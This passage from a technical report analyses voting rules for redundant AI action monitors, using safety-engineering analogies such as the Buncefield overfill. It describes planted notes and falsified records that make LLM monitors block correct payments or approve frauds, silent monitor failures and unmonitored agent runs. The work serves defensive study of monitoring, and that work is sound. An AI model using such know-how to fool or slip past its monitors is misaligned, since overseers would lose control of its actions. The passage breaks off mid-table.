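But both sets came from attacks that blocked correct payments, and neither attack could get a fraud approved. Using a single list meant assuming that if an attack could easily make a monitor block a payment, it could just as easily make that monitor approve a fraud. Zanolini therefore split the list into one for misses and one for false stops, and designed the second study to test that split. Plant engineers similarly use separate beta factors for misses and false trips, but Zanolini's lists also identify which monitors fail together.

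### When a rule can avoid both errors

Let $U$ be the set of all monitors. Let $\mathcal{A}$ list the sets that some attack can get to approve a dangerous action, and let $\mathcal{R}$ list the sets that some attack can get to reject a harmless one. A rule that makes neither error exists if and only if

$$A \cup R \neq U \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A} \text{ and } R \in \mathcal{R}$$

In words, no set from the first list and set from the second may cover all the monitors between them.

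To see why, suppose one such pair does cover all the monitors. When the attack behind $R$ hits a harmless action, only monitors outside $R$ still approve, and the rule has to let the action run. But those monitors all belong to $A$, so a dangerous action could get exactly the same approvals, and the rule would have to stop it. No rule can do both, because the votes are identical. This argument doesn't require the two attacks to hit the same action.

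If no two sets in $\mathcal{A}$ together cover all the monitors, it works to allow the action unless a single set in $\mathcal{A}$ contains every monitor that approves it. When each set consists of the monitors that read one source, the action needs approvals from monitors that read different sources.

Zanolini illustrates the condition with three monitors and an attacker who can either falsify one record or plant one note. A falsified record misleads any monitor that reads it, either into approving a bad payment or into rejecting a good one. A note can make language models reject a payment, but it does not affect a program that only compares fields.

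In the first group, a language model reads the invoice, and two rule programs read the vendor record and the portal. Any one attack misleads at most one monitor, so both lists contain only single monitors, and no pair covers all three. Requiring two approvals works in every case:

- If a note turns the model against a correct payment, the two programs still approve it.
- If someone falsifies the vendor record to block a correct payment, the model and the portal program still approve it.
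- If someone falsifies the invoice to support a fraud, only the model approves, and the payment stops.

The second group replaces the portal program with another language model. A single note can now make both models reject a correct payment, so the second list contains the pair of models. The first list still contains the remaining program alone, because a falsified vendor record can make it approve a fraud. Together, these entries cover all three monitors, so the rule receives the same verdicts when the program wrongly approves a fraud as when both models wrongly reject a correct payment.

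| Situation | Invoice model | Portal model | Vendor-record program | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, and a note turns both models against it | Stop | Stop | Allow | Allow |
| Fraud, supported by a falsified vendor record | Stop | Stop | Allow | Stop |

### Misses followed the records, false stops followed the models

In the second study, the list for misses contained exactly three sets, each made up of the four monitors that read one source. In 99.9% of the 3,120 attacked frauds, any monitors that wrongly approved all read the same source. Notes in the justification were nearly useless for getting frauds approved, and none got its target model to approve more than 8.3% of them.

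The same kind of note was very effective at blocking correct payments, but how many notes worked depended on the model. Averaged over each model's three monitors, all 38 notes aimed at one or two of the models made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments, while 17 did so for Qwen, 9 for Llama and none for Gemma. The largest sets in the second list had eight to ten monitors and included readers of all three sources.

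Sharing a model family barely predicted which monitors failed together. Its rank correlation with joint failure was 0.01, compared with 0.70 for sharing a source. This doesn't contradict the correlated errors found within families of language models, because those errors were mostly ordinary mistakes, while these failures were responses to attacks.

Zanolini also ran the twelve monitors without showing them the justification. No attack then fooled any monitor on as many as half of its payments, and the rate of false stops stayed within five percentage points of the rate without attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier, although withholding them does not protect against text planted in a source.

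### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini tuned each voting rule on half of the attacks, allowing it to approve at most 1% of frauds, and tested it on the other half.

| Rule for allowing a payment | Frauds allowed | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approvals | 0.1% | 33.2% |
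| At least 7 of 12 approvals | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approvals | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote was the best vote-counting rule, but it still blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-source rule, a gap of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). The gap shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini left the attacks aimed at one of the models out of the tuning and then tested the rules on those attacks.

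Plain counting does so badly because one falsified record can lead four monitors to approve a fraud, so a safe count has to require five approvals. A planted note can leave a correct payment with only two. The two-source rule needs only two approvals, provided they come from monitors that read different sources.

Nearly all of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so the false-stop rates of 0.9% and 7.4% measure how well each rule holds up when someone is trying to block payments. They are not the rates to expect in ordinary use.

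The two-source rule also relies on monitors that rarely approve a fraud by chance. Once a record is false, one stray approval from any of the eight monitors on the other two sources lets the fraud through. If each of the eight makes that mistake independently with probability $s$, the chance of a miss is

$$1-(1-s)^8$$

This is about 8% for $s$ = 1% and 57% for $s$ = 10%, so the rule would be a poor choice for twelve monitors that each miss one danger in ten. After a change to their instructions, Zanolini's monitors approved none of the 20 frauds that came without an attack. Under the original instructions, the Llama monitor on the vendor record approved 6 of 20. A stricter rule, which still blocks a fraud if one monitor wrongly approves it, allowed no frauds in the test but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

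### The worst-case test failed

Zanolini had predicted that no pair of sets from the two lists would cover all twelve monitors, but one pair did. A single planted note made ten monitors reject correct payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, and a falsified invoice can get them to approve a fraud. So no rule for combining these twelve monitors' verdicts is safe against every attack in the study and also lets every correct payment through. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so.

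The practical damage was smaller than the lists suggest, because they include every monitor that an attack fools at least half the time. Eight of the ten monitors read the vendor record or the portal, and the note fooled six of those eight on only 50% to 65% of payments. If the six erred independently at 60%, they would all reject the same payment about 5% of the time, so on most payments at least one monitor on a second source should still approve. Zanolini also searched for the most harmful attack on each rule. These attacks blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a simple majority.

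The study's planned second group added a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compares the payment with the vendor record. A note can't change the program's result, so under the attack that broke the condition, approvals came from the invoice and the vendor record. The condition then held for every attack measured. In this group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. Counting makes poor use of the program because the twelve other monitors can outvote it, whereas under the two-source rule a payment it approves needs only one more approval from another source.

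One program is not enough against an attacker who falsifies a record and manipulates every language model into misjudging the same payment. To keep approving correct payments when $b$ records are false, a company needs $2b+1$ monitors that can't be swayed by notes, each reading a different record. With one false record, the company needs three programs, and two of them must approve a payment.

Zanolini concedes that with three such programs the payment task would need no language models. But two of the three sources are an e-mail and a web page, which something has to read before a program can compare amounts. A program is also unlikely to detect that a payment matching every record is a duplicate unless someone has written a rule for that.

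### Stronger models

Zanolini then ran part of the pilot's test on larger models, without fixing hypotheses in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the instructions in the planted notes in all but one case. But each still approved frauds when its own source contained false payment details. A model can't tell that an account number is wrong if the only record it sees confirms it.

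With Opus and Astra, requiring approvals from two of the three sources allowed no frauds and blocked no correct payments on the half of the attacks held back for testing. Ordinary 2oo3 voting gives the same result when each source has one monitor, so counting sources instead of monitors helps only when several monitors share a source or some are easy to persuade. Requiring approval from all three sources blocked 31% of correct payments, because a monitor that reads a falsified record rejects them.

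DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, followed the notes about as readily as some of the small models did. Notes in the justification made it reject 45% of correct payments. When DeepSeek read all three sources, every rule either blocked at least about a third of correct payments or let frauds through, because one note can change the verdicts of all three monitors at once.

When an invoice appeared to have been tampered with, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments, even though it reported that all the fields matched. The other three models rejected none. A cautious accountant might do the same as Opus, so these rejections may not be errors. Suppose a rule program reads the vendor record, one model like Opus reads the invoice, and another reads the portal, and both the invoice and the portal look suspicious. If each model independently rejects 30% of correct payments, the two-source rule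 lets 91% through, while a rule that requires all three approvals lets through only 49%.

### Shared evidence as a common cause

A month before Zanolini's study, He and Yu (2026) argued in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that reviewers who share evidence are not independent voters, no matter how different their models are. They propose counting the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of the five read the same outdated data feed, that number is one.

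Adding reviewers can't improve that figure if the number of required approvals stays the same, because every group that could approve the action before still can. Improving it requires changing what the reviewers read or how many of them must agree.

In a simulation by He and Yu, dangerous actions needed approval from two of three reviewers to proceed. When three different models shared one faulty source, the group approved 96.8% of the actions. When three copies of one model each read a separate source, only one of which was faulty, the group approved 6.7%. These figures follow mostly from the simulation's assumptions. In one setting, each reviewer has a 94% chance of passing on a fault in its source, which already implies that at least two of three will do so 99% of the time. The comparison also leaves out any fault shared by all copies of a model, so it can't show that mixing models is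 useless. Zanolini's results are better evidence because real models produced the verdicts.

In an earlier paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), the same researchers proved that a shared cause sets a floor under the miss rate. If a false record appears in 2% of frauds and misleads everyone who reads it, any number of monitors that all read that record will miss at least 2% of frauds. With three monitors on three records, two of which must approve, two records have to be false. If records are false independently, that happens in

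$$3(0.02)^2 - 2(0.02)^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

of frauds. Someone who can falsify one record may well be able to falsify a second, so the real figure is probably higher.

The same problem affects juries. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that this requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, that cause is usually the evidence all the jurors have seen. Adding jurors can reduce the effect of individual misjudgements, but it can't correct misleading evidence.

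### How often independent records exist

All of this requires independent records, and the payment study had three by design. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how common independent records are. They counted the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove every record of a fact. If a country's sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations list, the two records count as one, because corrupting the UN entry changes both.

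Among 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, about 75% of the entries relied on a single organisation, and only about 15% on three or more. These figures may overstate how many entries have independent support, because some organisations that look separate may rely on the same information.

Software packages, which coding agents often install, had a similar problem. None of 450 packages from the npm registry had three independent records of where the code came from. For 16% of them, three records appeared to confirm the source: the registry entry, a signed build record, and the code repository. But GitHub hosts the repository and also produced the build record, so one compromised repository could falsify both.

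If one of two records may be false and they disagree, a monitor can only stop the payment. With a third record, it can follow the two that agree and let a correct payment through. In general, tolerating $k$ false records without blocking correct actions requires more than $2k$ independent records. Two records are enough for safety when one may be false, but the false record can stop a correct payment.

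Pandey and colleagues also tested a payment checker that reads each of five documents separately and allows one to disagree with the rest. They ran 54 attacks, each with one tampered document. When the models read all the documents together and nothing checked the result, four of the five models tested made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. With the checker, none of the five made the fraudulent payment. But the same model read every document for the checker, and the researchers acknowledge that a systematic reading error could affect several documents at once.

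They don't trust the documents for the bank account, which is the detail a fraudster most needs to change. Their design treats the account as having a single source and relies on two outside checks: the bank must confirm that the account matches the payee's name, and the account must be on a list approved in advance. Zanolini's test assumed that three independent records all give the right account. A real company may have copied the account in its vendor record from an old invoice, in which case the vendor record and the invoice would not be independent.

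Some actions outside finance involve facts that separate records can confirm. One of He and Yu's examples is a proposal to delete a database copy that still has three active queries. A faulty usage metric shows none, but the network traffic and the database's status both show it is in use. Monitors that read different records would have a good chance of catching this mistake. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks of this kind but had not yet run real models on them.

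Records help much less in deciding whether the user wanted the action at all, which is what Claude Code's classifier usually got wrong in its misses. A repository shows which branches are old and who created them, but not whether a request to clean them up included the remote ones. Zanolini's monitors do not check whether the request itself is legitimate, so a payment requested from a hacked account would pass if it matched all three records. The study also did not cover judgement calls, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate.

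## Buncefield and planted test cases: finding out whether a safeguard still works

If a monitor that reads separate records fails silently, it is easy to mistake for one that has had nothing to stop. Fuel depots have the same problem with overfill switches, which may go years without being needed. Technicians periodically tested the switch on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north-west of London, but it still failed on 11 December 2005, when the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

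### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch

The official account of the causes is *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, at 18:50 on the Saturday. A gauge measured the level, showed it on a screen in the control room and fed three alarms. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

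At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stayed still while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors normally waited for an alarm before acting. The switch didn't respond either. Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37, and the vapour exploded about 24 minutes later, probably because the firewater pump sparked as it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

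On paper the tank had three alarms and a switch, but one stuck gauge disabled all the alarms. Staff knew the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times staff called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found the cause. The site's defect log contained none of the 14 failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

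Depot staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but the tank stayed in use without a working one until July. A neighbouring tank went at least nine months without one. As either the gauge or the switch became less reliable, the depot depended more on the other, yet management never examined how unreliable the two were together. The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button.

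### How the test could disable the switch

Inside the tank, a weight hung from the switch. If the floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved up and triggered the shutdown. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever on the outside, which moved the magnet even though the lid had not risen. The technician was then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there.

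The lever could also drop below the horizontal, a position useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912 this position disabled the switch, because the rising lid could no longer trigger it. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could fall into the disabled position or a technician could leave it there.

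A switch that had been disabled for weeks would still have passed its next test because, according to the regulators, raising the lever set off the alarm from any starting position. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

More frequent tests would not have solved the problem. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a test leaves the device disabled until the next one. Added to the usual average for hidden faults, this gives roughly

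$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} + \delta$$

If one test in 20 leaves the plant device disabled, its PFD under yearly tests rises from 0.033 to 0.083. Monthly tests would cut the original 0.033 to 0.003 but leave the added 0.05 unchanged, because each test is another opportunity to make the same mistake.

### Faults that a proof test cannot find

The lever test also skipped part of the mechanism. It moved the magnet directly, so it couldn't show whether the lid would lift the weight. A test's *proof-test coverage*, here $\kappa$, is the fraction of hidden faults it can reveal.

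To derive the PFD, split the hidden faults into two streams. Faults that the test can reveal arise at a rate of $\kappa\lambda$ and last half a test interval on average. The others arise at a rate of $(1-\kappa)\lambda$ and stay until someone replaces or fully overhauls the device, after a time $T$. Each stream contributes its own average:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\kappa\lambda\tau}{2} + \frac{(1-\kappa)\lambda T}{2}$$

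For the same device with a life of ten years:

| Coverage | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.033 | 0.0028 |
| 90% | 0.063 | 0.035 |

Missing one fault in ten nearly doubles the PFD under yearly tests. Under monthly tests, it makes the PFD about 13 times higher, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults the test can't find. Improving a monthly test therefore lowers the PFD far more than running it more often.

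### What can fail silently in an AI monitor

A monitor has no gears to stick, but people keep changing it and the systems around it. Several kinds of change can make it miss more without producing an error message:

- The model behind it changes. Anthropic published an outside comparison of Claude Code and Codex in August 2026, with a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's monitor the week before, which could change the results.
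- Someone edits the prompt or a filter. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that Anthropic occasionally updates the filters in its internal monitoring without evaluating how many dangerous cases the new version still catches.
- The agent gets new tools or new work, and so proposes kinds of action that the monitor's instructions don't cover.
- Some actions never reach the monitor, perhaps because a new product sends them by another route.

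An agent whose actions never reach the monitor is in the same position as a supervisor pressing the unconnected stop button. If $u$ is the share of dangerous actions that bypass the monitor, the overall miss rate is

$$u + (1-u)\,m$$

The share of dangerous actions that go unchecked matters more than the share of traffic that does, and it can be much larger. OpenAI reported that its monitoring of internal agents left less than 0.1% of traffic unchecked. But Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitors did not run on the evaluations in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rein and Kaufman (2026) found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that some of OpenAI's training runs had also gone unmonitored. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to cover training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

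### Planting dangerous actions

A monitor's proof test is a planted case, an action the team knows to be dangerous. The case must do no harm if the monitor misses it. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, for example, only the text of the prompt changed. A team can also direct the action at a dummy database or a disconnected tool.

What a test covers depends on how the planted case reaches the monitor. A script that sends the case straight to the model tests the model and its prompt, much as the lever tested the magnet. It doesn't test whether the agent's real actions reach the monitor, or whether the surrounding code blocks an action when the monitor returns a stop. To test those, a test agent has to propose the action by the normal route, from every product and type of session where agents work.

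Testing a monitor with a planted case can also leave it disabled. Suppose a team switches the monitor to a mode that only records verdicts, so that the test doesn't interrupt anyone, and forgets to switch it back. The test results look fine, but the monitor no longer blocks dangerous actions. Running another planted case when the team believes it has restored the normal settings would reveal the mistake.

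### How often to test

Suppose a monitor develops a silent fault once every 200 days on average and each test finds any fault present. A fault then lasts half a test interval on average, so the monitor is degraded for $7/400$, or 1.75%, of the time with weekly tests and 7.5% with tests every 30 days. The last column of the table assumes that the tests can't find one in ten faults, and that these last until a yearly audit.

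| Test interval | Time degraded, tests find every fault | Time degraded, tests find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25% | 9.4% |
| 7 days | 1.75% | 10.7% |
| 30 days | 7.5% | 15.9% |

Infrequent testing raises the average miss rate proportionally more for a good monitor than for a poor one. If a monitor normally misses 10% of dangerous actions and misses all of them when it fails, its average miss rate is 11.6% with weekly tests and 16.8% with 30-day tests. For a monitor that normally misses only 1%, the averages are 2.7% and 8.4%.

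Many faults also lower the catch rate without stopping the monitor altogether, and a small test can easily overlook them. Suppose each weekly test has 20 planted cases and the team investigates if the monitor misses five or more. If the monitor's usual miss rate is 10%, this raises a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. A fault that raises the miss rate to 50% almost always triggers an investigation, but one that raises it to 20% does so only 37% of the time. If a test finds a fault with probability $p$, the fault lasts for $1/p - 1/2$ intervals on average, and the share of time degraded becomes

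$$\lambda\tau\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For $p$ = 37% and weekly tests, that is nearly 8%, slightly worse than 30-day tests that always find the fault.

Many of a monitor's faults, unlike the sticking of a gauge, come from deliberate changes. Running the planted cases before each new model version, prompt or filter goes live would catch some of these faults before they do harm. If this removed four fifths of the silent faults, only one per 1,000 days would be left for the regular tests to find, and testing every 30 days would leave the monitor degraded 1.5% of the time.

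### How many cases a claim needs

Finding a fault takes fewer cases than showing that a monitor rarely misses. A monitor with miss rate $m$ stops $n$ independent cases in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/m$. So if a monitor stops about 300 planted cases without a miss, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such cases. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the monitor misses one case, the 1% bound takes about 470 cases instead of 300.

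A test can include many attacks but rarely need the monitor to stop one. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models. For each model, 720 attempts without a success would support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, or about 4% if ten runs of one scenario count as one test. But with auto mode and the other safeguards off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, which would be two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The result is good evidence that the whole product resists these attacks, but it is almost no evidence that the monitor works, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack.

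Tests of human reviewers need even more material. People miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare, as the radiologists did, so the planted cases have to be rare too. If one prompt in 100 is a planted case, 300 planted cases require 30,000 prompts.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Multiplying two monitors' separate bounds would assume that they err independently, as with pairs of programs. If each monitor has stopped the same 300 planted cases and either can stop an action (1oo2), the data support a bound of 1% for the pair, the same as for each monitor. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted cases, each stopped by at least one monitor. The tests should also cover the code that combines the verdicts and blocks the action, so that its failures are counted.

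A chain of reviewers needs the same kind of test. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic check the monitoring of their own internal agents. The monitors work offline, meaning they review an agent's actions afterwards, and people then examine some of what the monitors flag. Both companies test the monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

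Such tests show whether the monitor flags the attack. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitor does so but not how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer, even though later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

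At Anthropic, the later filters remove almost everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that about 50 of them reach human review, or one in 2,000. This may be perfectly reasonable if nearly all the flags are false. But a dangerous transcript has to pass every stage to get a response, so the catch rates multiply. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. If the filters kept 90% of the dangerous transcripts and the reviewers recognised 90% of those, the whole chain would catch

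$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 65\%$$

The two 90% figures are invented. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review at the end of the chain.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output that they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends publishing the time between an attack and its detection. That delay matters especially for offline monitoring, because a reviewer who notices a deleted database the next morning is too late to stop the deletion.

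### Why the test needs harmless cases

A monitor that stops everything would pass any test containing only dangerous cases. Since Claude Code blocks any action without a readable verdict, a classifier that returned only garbled text would have a perfect catch rate on such a test.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, then measures how many bad runs it catches. Comparing catch rates at the same false-stop rate prevents a monitor from looking better merely because it is set to flag runs more readily.

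Harmless cases are easy to collect, since nearly all real actions are harmless, but they have to include some that look dangerous. A force-push that the user explicitly asked for is a better test than a thousand directory listings. When false stops are rare, the test also needs many cases. At a rate of 0.4%, 300 harmless actions produce about one false stop, so a test of that size could hardly show whether the rate had doubled.

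False stops can also help reveal that a monitor has failed. If a monitor normally stops 0.4% of ordinary actions, the chance of it checking 750 in a row without a stop is about 5%, so a longer run without one suggests that it has failed. Buncefield had no comparable check on its gauge. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level didn't match the filling data, which might have alerted the supervisors to the flat reading before the tank overflowed. A normal rate of stops doesn't show that a monitor still recognises danger, so planted cases are still needed.

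### Apollo's retest of Claude Code's classifier

Planted cases lose some of their value once a developer has used them to improve the monitor, because the monitor may improve only on those cases. Apollo Research allowed for this in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the monitoring classifier had missed, and withheld another set. Anthropic then revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo tested it again.

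On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that fall comes from attacks Anthropic had studied, so the unseen set alone is the better guide. If the classifier had started at 12% there too, it would have ended at

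$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%$$

This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so the uncertainty is hard to judge. With 300 attacks, for example, a measured miss rate of 7% would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 10%.

The newly missed 2% are a reason to rerun old cases after every change, even a clear improvement. They are less than a quarter of the estimated remaining misses, but a user who relied on the old version to stop one of those actions would have had no warning that the new one allowed it.

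### When planted cases do not resemble real danger

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher, since an openly malicious action may be easier to recognise than an honest mistake about what the user wanted. In the stress test on ambiguous requests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it checked.

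The comparison with a proof test is weakest in how closely the test matches the real danger. A technician can raise the pressure at a transmitter to 48 bar, the same pressure it has to detect in an emergency. Even in plants the match can fail, as with the Norwegian riser valves that closed properly only at normal pressure. But the dangerous actions an AI monitor has to detect can't be measured on a single scale, and the people who invent the planted cases may overlook the same dangers as those who wrote the monitor's instructions.

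Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, kept the monitor and the tasks the same, and the measured miss rate still ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how they made the test cases. Against a spread that wide, the difference between 300 and 3,000 cases hardly matters. More cases of one kind give a more precise answer about that kind only. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangers that resemble the planted cases, which make up 80% of real dangers, and half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

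$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10.8\%$$

and no number of clean results on the planted cases would reveal it.

Planted cases are more trustworthy for detecting change. If a monitor caught 95 of 100 cases last month and catches 60 of the same 100 today, something has gone wrong, however artificial the cases are. A steady score is less reassuring, because the agent may have started doing things that the cases don't cover. GovAI therefore recommends making synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones. Otherwise, outsiders would learn little from the percentages it wants companies to publish.

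Real incidents provide realistic test cases, but only for dangers that someone noticed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks alongside audits of current internal traffic. Audits can find dangers that nobody thought to plant, but random audits require a lot of reading. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a monitor misses 10% of those, only about one allowed action in 10,000 is a miss, and an auditor would have to read about 30,000 allowed actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. If irreversible actions make up 0.8% of the total and include all the dangerous ones, auditing only those would reduce the number to about 210.

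## Choosing a configuration: what the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Voting rule | Shared cause | Cost of a false stop | How a hidden failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline transmitters | 2oo3 | Same design, installation or calibration | Lost production and a risky restart | Proof tests |
| Airliner sensors | The computers reject the reading furthest from the mean | Two sensors of one type froze at almost the same angle | A dive | Comparison with other data, such as fuel burned |
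| 27 programs | Majority of three | Inputs that are hard for every programmer | Depends on the use | Comparison with a well-tested program |
| Panels of language models | Mostly majority | Similar training and hard cases | Depends on the use | Test cases with known answers |
| Claude Code's two stages | 2oo2 | Same model and same messages | Usually one retry | Planted attacks and later review |
| Person and classifier | 1oo2 or 2oo2 | Few shared errors, but a weak human reviewer | An interruption | A swapped prompt |
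| Payment monitors | Approvals from two sources | One false record or one planted note | A late payment | Simulated attacks |
| Buncefield tank | Gauge alarms or switch | One gauge fed all three alarms | An interrupted delivery | A lever test that skipped part of the switch |

No single voting rule suits all of these cases. The best rule depends on how often each monitor errs, how many errors the monitors share, how rare dangerous actions are and how bad each kind of error is. A designer who has values for all four can calculate the best rule.

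### One design, worked in full

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and stops 1% of harmless ones. A cause that affects all the monitors at once accounts for 20% of each monitor's misses and 10% of its false stops. These values are invented, but the 20% for misses is not far from the 15% that the Norwegian field study proposed for transmitters.

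Tunctürk and colleagues' version of the beta factor splits each error rate into a shared and an independent part. For misses,

$$m_c = 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02, \qquad m_i = \frac{0.10 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} = 0.0816$$

The division by 0.98 is there because a monitor can miss an action independently only if the shared cause hasn't already made it miss. Under 1oo2, a dangerous action gets through if the shared cause strikes or if both monitors miss it independently:

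$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0816^2 = 2.65\%$$

Under 2oo3, the second term becomes the chance that at least two of three monitors miss the action:

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times (3 \times 0.0816^2 - 2 \times 0.0816^3) = 3.85\%$$

For false stops, the shared part is 0.001, the independent part is 0.00901, and the formulas swap as usual. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless.

| Arrangement | Miss | False stop | Misses per 100,000 actions | False stops per 100,000 actions | Share of stops that are right |
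|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 1oo2 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 2.7 | 1,890 | 5% |
| 2oo2 | 17.3% | 0.11% | 17.3 | 108 | 43% |
| 2oo3 | 3.9% | 0.12% | 3.9 | 124 | 44% |

The 2oo3 vote produces fewer false stops and misses fewer dangers than a single monitor. It averages only 2.02 calls per action, because the third monitor has to run only when the first two disagree, which happens on about 1.8% of actions. A 1oo2 pair averages 1.99 calls, since it can skip the second call whenever the first monitor stops the action.

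If only two monitors are available, 1oo2 is better than 2oo2 when a miss is more than about 121 times as bad as a false stop, and 2oo2 is better below that ratio. A single monitor's error rates lie exactly halfway between those of the two pairs, so one of the pairs is always at least as good as a single monitor, apart from the price of the extra calls.

### The break-even between 1oo2 and 2oo3

Compared with 2oo3, 1oo2 has 1.20 fewer misses and 1,766 more false stops per 100,000 actions. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than

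$$R = \frac{1{,}890 - 124}{3.85 - 2.65} \approx 1{,}470$$

false stops.

Counting only the actions that exactly one of three monitors votes to stop gives the same number. In 100,000 actions, about 2,649 of these are harmless and 1.8 are dangerous, a ratio of 1,470 to one. A 2oo3 vote lets them all run, and 1oo3 stops them all. A 1oo2 pair leaves out one of the three monitors, so it stops about two thirds of the harmless ones and two thirds of the dangerous ones. 1oo2 is therefore never the best use of three monitors. 2oo3 is better if a miss is less than 1,470 times as bad as a false stop, and otherwise 1oo3 is better, with 2.1 misses and 2,773 false stops per 100,000 actions.

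Whether a miss does as much harm as 1,470 false stops depends largely on who handles the stops. If each one interrupts a person for a minute, together they take about 25 hours. Losing a production database probably does more harm than that, but deleting a branch that a colleague can restore in ten minutes doesn't. If the agent handles each false stop with a ten-second retry, the total delay is only about four hours, and a much smaller accident would justify the stricter rule. A designer who knows the error rates for each kind of action can therefore use different rules for different kinds, such as 1oo3 for irreversible deletions and 2oo3 for the rest.

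### Changing the assumptions

With $b$ for the base rate, and $M$ and $F$ for the miss and false-stop rates of each arrangement, the general formula is

$$R = \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{F_{1oo2} - F_{2oo3}}{M_{2oo3} - M_{1oo2}}$$

The next table varies the shared fraction of misses and the base rate and keeps everything else the same. The last three columns show how many times as bad as a false stop a miss must be before 1oo2 beats 2oo3.

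| Misses shared | 1oo2 misses | 2oo3 misses | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
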